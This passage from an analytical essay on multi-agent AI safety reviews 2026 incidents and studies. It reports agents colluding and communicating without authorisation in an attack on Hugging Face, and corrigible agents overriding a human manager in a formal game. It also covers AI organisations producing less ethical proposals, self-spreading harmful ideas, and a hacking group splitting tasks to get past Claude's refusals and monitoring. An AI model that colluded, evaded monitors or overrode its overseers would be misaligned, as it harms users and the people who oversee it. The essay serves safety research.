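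UK AISI concluded from its own incident that it should control internet access more strictly, monitor tests while they run, and design evaluations better. None of these lessons is specifically about interaction between agents. UK AISI also planned to have METR review the incident independently. Neither organisation announced a new team or budget for multi-agent safety in its report.

Some of the activity that looks like a response to the attack started earlier. Google DeepMind and its partners opened their funding call in June, before the attack. Anthropic published its experiments on 13 August, but they almost certainly began before OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, because they included 120 four-hour runs for each model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also came out in August. It is a sign of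 interest from a government outside the usual centres of AI development, and it has a chapter on agents under "singular governance" (roughly, a team with one owner).

The clearest change is in what investigators ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, when an AI agent misbehaves, METR thinks outsiders should establish, among other things, whether different copies of the model colluded and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The Hugging Face investigation covered collusion but not the role of training runs. METR said that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

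By early October 2026, the incidents had produced detailed evidence and a few promises, but not yet any visible increase in staff or funding to count.

### Better teams or safer ones?

Companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents work well together, so some of their research on groups of agents is not safety research. The table sorts the work described above by what it measures or is meant to improve.

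| Work | What it measures or improves | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search for security flaws | Flaws found by a group | Performance |
| Anthropic's group decisions | How often groups use what each member knows | Performance, with some relevance to safety |
| Anthropic's conflicting instructions | Sabotage and truces | Safety |
| Anthropic's pricing game | Collusion between sellers | Safety |
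| Vending-Bench Arena | Success against rival businesses | Performance, unless someone examines the agents' conduct |
| OpenAI's training with a collaboration tool | Faster work by teams of agents | Performance |
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Rules and monitoring for networks of agents | Safety |

Another Anthropic experiment shows that better teamwork can have little to do with safety. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. The oldest models made many conflicting changes, so most never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by rarely working on the same files, and only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted. The games were still bad. These findings are useful to a company that sells coding agents, but the only harm involved was wasted work.

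Research on teamwork between models can create safety problems. OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool so that they can divide up large tasks. It believes that some models generalised from this to looking for other agents even when they didn't have the tool. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. It would be misleading to count this training as multi-agent safety research, because it is a likely cause of the incident.

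Outsiders can't tell how much of either kind of research a company does. Companies rarely publish how many people work on a subject or what internal tests they run. Anderson could only guess that Anthropic trains its agents to work in teams much as OpenAI does. OpenAI removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained and used its research model, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators had influenced some of its wording.

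Companies may be doing more safety work than they publish, which would make the area less neglected than it looks. They may also be seeing more problems than they report, which would make it more neglected. For example, Anthropic says that behaviour it had observed in real use inspired its experiment on conflicting instructions, but it doesn't say what happened or how often.

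## If little work is done, is that a mistake?

Around 3% of listed AI safety research is about interacting agents, and at most about 4% of AI safety researchers work on the topic. Those figures can't show whether the effort is too small. An extra dollar does more good where the risk is larger and where research is more likely to reduce it, and a field may be small because its risk is smaller or harder to reduce through research.

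A simple model combines the three things. Suppose that each doubling of spending on an area removes the same amount of risk. If spending *x* removes *k* ln *x*, the next dollar removes *k*/*x*, where *k* reflects both the size of the risk and how well research can reduce it. If one area gets $3 million, another gets $97 million, and *k* is the same for both, the next dollar does about 32 times as much good in the smaller area. If *k* is 32 times lower in the smaller area, the next dollar does equally well in either, so there is no reason to move money. On this model, 3% is the right share for an area with 3% of the total *k*. Someone who thinks interacting agents account for a tenth of the risk that research could remove should want roughly three times the present effort.

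Nobody has measured *k*. The model also exaggerates the value of early money, which achieves little if hardly anyone is ready to use it. In 2024, for example, the Cooperative AI Foundation had more money than projects it wanted to fund. But the model does show that a sceptic has to argue that someone else will do the work, that *k* is small, or that the research does harm and *k* is negative.

### Will companies do it anyway?

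Customers lose time and money when their agents can't work with other people's agents, so they will pay more for agents that can. Companies will then do the research needed to build such agents, with budgets far larger than any charity's. If so, a charity that funds research on cooperation is paying for work that companies would have done anyway. The funders of the June 2026 call accept this argument for part of the field, since they expect market forces to solve some of its problems.

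The argument also depends on customers paying for the kind of cooperation that everyone else needs. This is roughly true when a team of agents has one owner, but much less true when the agents' owners are strangers to each other. An airline will pay for a booking agent that negotiates smoothly with travellers' assistants, but it will pay just as gladly for one that gets more money out of travellers. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch argued that existential risk is most likely to come from externalities, which are harms to people who are outside a transaction and so aren't the customers.

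Companies do sometimes fix conduct that makes money. For example, Anthropic left out the training that had made Claude models lie and form cartels in a business simulation. But it could see the problem because the simulation had its agents compete with one another, and a company has less reason to look for harm to someone else's users. The objection is therefore a good reason not to spend charitable money on teamwork, but a weak reason not to spend it on multi-principal systems.

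### Would aligned agents sort out the rest?

The case for working on single-agent safety first has three premises. The first is that an agent working against its own user is the most dangerous kind of failure. The second is that once agents do what their users want, people can handle most of the remaining problems with existing means, such as contracts, markets and courts. The third is that the rest can wait because aligned AI will help solve it.

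Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended a moderate version of this view in comments on Critch's 2020 post. He wrote that if people could align one system with one user, there would be some "default" ways to approach the case of many systems and many users, but he agreed that many important problems would remain. He supported a broad range of work but would not put multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice near the top of his own list. Another commenter understood Critch to mean that companies' incentives would mostly take care of single systems, while governance would be much harder. The commenter disagreed with that ranking but thought he and Critch might agree about how strong the incentives are.

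In the same discussion, Critch argued that research on making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions mostly leads companies to release them sooner, since companies release a product once it is reliable enough. If the same holds for alignment, solving the single-agent problem first would put many agents into the world sooner, before anyone had prepared for their interactions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the paper by Critch and David Krueger that the interview was about, repeatedly stresses that safety research can itself do harm, and this is one way it could. Critch's argument is a reason to work on both problems at once, but it doesn't show that aligned agents would fail to cope with those interactions.

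Three studies from 2026 give more direct evidence on whether good behaviour in single agents carries over to groups.

### Two agents that each accept correction

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they are together. Hammond also led the 2025 taxonomy.

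The analysis starts from an existing model of one agent and one person. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or refuse. Acting is worth *u* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is unsure what *u* is. The person knows, but makes mistakes, and approves with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*u*/*β*</sup>), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. Waiting helps because the person will probably block a harmful action, but the person may also block a good one. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, waiting is its best choice exactly when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*). So the agent defers only when it is unsure enough about *u*. When *σ* and *β* are both 1, for example, it waits if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

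Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Since 0.48 is below the limit, each would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. The table lists agent 1's expected value first, then agent 2's.

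| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39. It expects 0.41 if it instead overrides the manager and launches, because the manager then can't run only the other campaign, which agent 1 thinks would lose money. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random, and both agents expect less from it than from both waiting.

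Anna's and Ben's restaurant assistants have a similar problem, but they serve different people, while the advertising agents serve the same firm and will receive the same real payoff. The advertising agents disagree only about the facts, so aligning each of them more closely with the firm wouldn't help.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in their model, corrigible agents stay corrigible together, however many there are, when the effects of their actions simply add up. Nobody has tested this on AI systems. Even a small departure from adding up can break the result. If running both of two agents' actions brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 faces an effective mean of 0.55 once the other acts, which is over the limit. They say such failures are the norm for other ways of combining payoffs, but leave most of the supporting plots to a longer version of the paper.

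The result also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't talk, and keep their estimates even though each knows that the other disagrees. It depends on the manager's mistakes too, because if the manager always picked the best option available, an agent could never expect to do worse by waiting than by acting.

An earlier version of the paper has a more hopeful example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues give each country a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system that expects the other either to act or to wait should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Both waiting is stable, so a trustworthy hotline between the countries might be enough. The paper still classes the pair as incorrigible, because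 both acting is also stable. The work refutes the claim that aligned agents *must* behave well together, but it doesn't show how often they would fail to.

### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with organisations made of several copies of the same model. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, set 12 tasks in which profit and ethics conflicted. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business proposal for a client, and each task was modelled on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. The lender Countrywide had pursued the same goals through discriminatory lending, which cost it $355 million. The other two tasks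 were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. "Ethics" here means keeping to the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude or, in the software tasks, recommending less misinformation and missing fewer sepsis cases. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. A language model gave these scores, so people also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents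 0.72 and organisations 0.38, a smaller gap than the model's 0.85 and 0.42.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split up the work, so an agent asked only for financial projections didn't think about who might get hurt. Agents that did raise concerns had little effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a reviewer approved a plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

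Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The best evidence for putting single agents first is that a newer model, with no special treatment for groups, removed more than 90% of the gap between single agents and organisations in two settings. In the third, both improved and the gap stayed the same. Testing Opus 4.5 alone could not have shown which tasks would keep the gap.

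The result also varies by developer. Shen and colleagues found a large gap for another Claude model, Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. This gives little reassurance about the OpenAI models, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

The study also weakens the argument that companies will do the work anyway. A client choosing between Opus 4.1's proposals by their business value would have bought the organisation's proposals.

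### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the problem is manageable. A mind virus is an idea that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on. The researchers developed such ideas by having a language model rewrite them over many rounds and keeping the versions that spread best.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one held the idea from the start. Another agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and among copies of Gemini 3 Flash. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Seriously harmful actions were rare even among infected agents.

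The other setting was a chain of brief meetings between pairs of agents, which kept their files after each meeting but lost their conversation history. Here the ideas included an instruction, which ranged from leaving an advert in a file to deleting a user's files. Most infected agents (88%) had copied the idea into a file that they loaded at the start of every session. These agents infected their next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for the rest. The average infection rate was about 50% per meeting, so an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met more than two others.

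Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions completely stopped the spread. The warning worked even when the researchers bred new ideas to get past it, and warned agents often talked infected ones out of the idea. Ideas also failed to spread through posts on a copy of a social network for agents, except when the researchers added a conventional computer virus. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread ideas this way but no evidence of great success. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited risk".

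Sonnet 4.6 resisted in the chain without being warned, which again suggests that training one model well can protect a group. But immunity in one setting didn't reliably carry over to another. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to the AI-supremacy idea in the coding team, was about as easy to infect in the chain as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

A warning also works best against a danger that someone can describe in advance, and bad behaviour can spread without any suspicious message:

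- In repeated three-player games, agents drifted toward antisocial behaviour simply by playing, according to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026). Repeating their original instructions often made this worse, though reinforcing traits the model already had did help.
- Agents that were aligned when tested alone could adopt the opposite positions as a group, because each conformed to the others, as *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports.
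- Agents that rarely start a harmful shortcut may still follow one that reaches them as another agent's established plan, according to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The last of these resembles the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents joined in after others had begun. Anderson suggests that the results on mind viruses may be mild partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would really arise and spread among agents.

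The studies support a weaker version of the objection. Better single agents make many group failures rarer, but without testing groups, it is hard to predict which failures will remain. The evidence also comes mostly from agents with one principal, where agreement should be easiest. Agrawal and colleagues expect multi-principal systems to be harder, but leave them for future work.

### Does better cooperation make collusion easier?

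Agents need the same abilities to collude as to cooperate. They must be able to communicate, predict one another and make credible promises. If research on cooperation improves these abilities in general, and if collusion against people is worse than a failure to cooperate, the research could do more harm than good.

Critch raised a version of this worry in 2020, and Dafoe and colleagues listed collusion among the possible downsides of their own programme. The restaurant game shows why collusion is a risk. Suppose two petrol stations face the same payoffs as Anna and Ben, where keeping prices high corresponds to holding one table and undercutting corresponds to grabbing many. A promise to hold one table if and only if the other assistant does would rescue Anna's and Ben's evening, but the same kind of promise about keeping prices high would create a cartel.

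The two cases differ in their effect on everyone else. Suppose high prices cost drivers 5 points (an invented figure). The stations together gain 4 points by cooperating (6 instead of 2), so society as a whole loses 1. A method based only on the players' own payoffs can't distinguish the two cases.

Anderson describes a similar dilemma in how companies train agents to work in groups:

- Agents trained only to cooperate may learn to defer to the group, and to communicate in compressed ways that people find hard to monitor.
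- Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may free-ride, claim credit for others' work, or hide their own so that nobody can steal it.
- Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others. Training them to resist exploitation may tie them more tightly to their current goal, which would make them harder to correct.

He adds that using another model to penalise bad behaviour won't solve this. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward, agents have an incentive to learn subtler forms of it, or even to collude with the monitor.

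One reply is that refusing to fund the research wouldn't stop these abilities from being developed. Companies already train agents to work together because teams are useful, and OpenAI thinks that its own training of this kind contributed to the Hugging Face attack. A charity that stayed away would remove some safety research but leave most of the growth in these abilities unchanged.

That reply doesn't justify every project, because some research adds to what agents can do, while other research mostly adds to what people can see or prevent. Auditing agents for collusion is the second kind, although publishing a detection method may also help agents evade it. Design matters too. If agents had to register their conditional promises where a regulator could read them, Anna's and Ben's assistants could still use such promises, but a cartel that did so would reveal itself. The danger of collusion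 is therefore a stronger objection to general work on cooperative ability than to multi-agent safety as a whole. It may also give funders a better reason to be selective about cooperative AI than the survey respondents' modest importance scores do.

### Is it too early?

Research on systems that hardly exist yet may turn out to be about the wrong systems. A funder facing that risk should wait if little harm is likely in the meantime and the same work will be cheaper and better informed in a few years. Hammond and colleagues conceded part of this argument in 2025 by acknowledging that multi-agent systems were still rare.

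The results with Opus 4.5 also partly support the objection. If a team had spent two years trying to close the ethics gap in Opus 4.1's consultancies, most of the gap would have disappeared anyway with a newer model. Findings about particular models can go out of date before a typical grant ends.

But the claim that such systems hardly exist is weaker than it was in 2025. Moltbook connected tens of thousands of agents at its peak. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anderson says the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents, so neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the campaign. He also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately fails against attacks of this kind. With the incidents of 2026, researchers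 now have real cases to study.

Waiting does more harm if mistakes are hard to undo. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that dislodging an established belief from a population of agents was harder than preventing it from taking hold. In the study of conformity, agents likewise stayed in their misaligned positions after the manipulation had stopped. Both results come from simulated groups, and developers of real agents can change the agents' instructions or switch them off. That becomes harder when the agents belong to many owners, none of whom can reset the whole network.

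The objection is strongest against attempts to predict what goals future groups of agents will have. For example, Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend towards ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and so recruits more agents. He calls part of this argument speculative and acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face attack stuck to the unambitious goal of doing well on their tests. Such questions may be easy to settle in a few years, when there is more evidence.

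This argument is weaker against work that doesn't depend on today's models. The proof about off-switches will apply to any future agents that fit its assumptions. Tests can also stay useful after their results are out of date, if other researchers can rerun them on new models. Shen's and Papadopoulos's teams have published their code, so anyone with access to a newer model can check whether the news-recommendation gap has closed or the warning still works.
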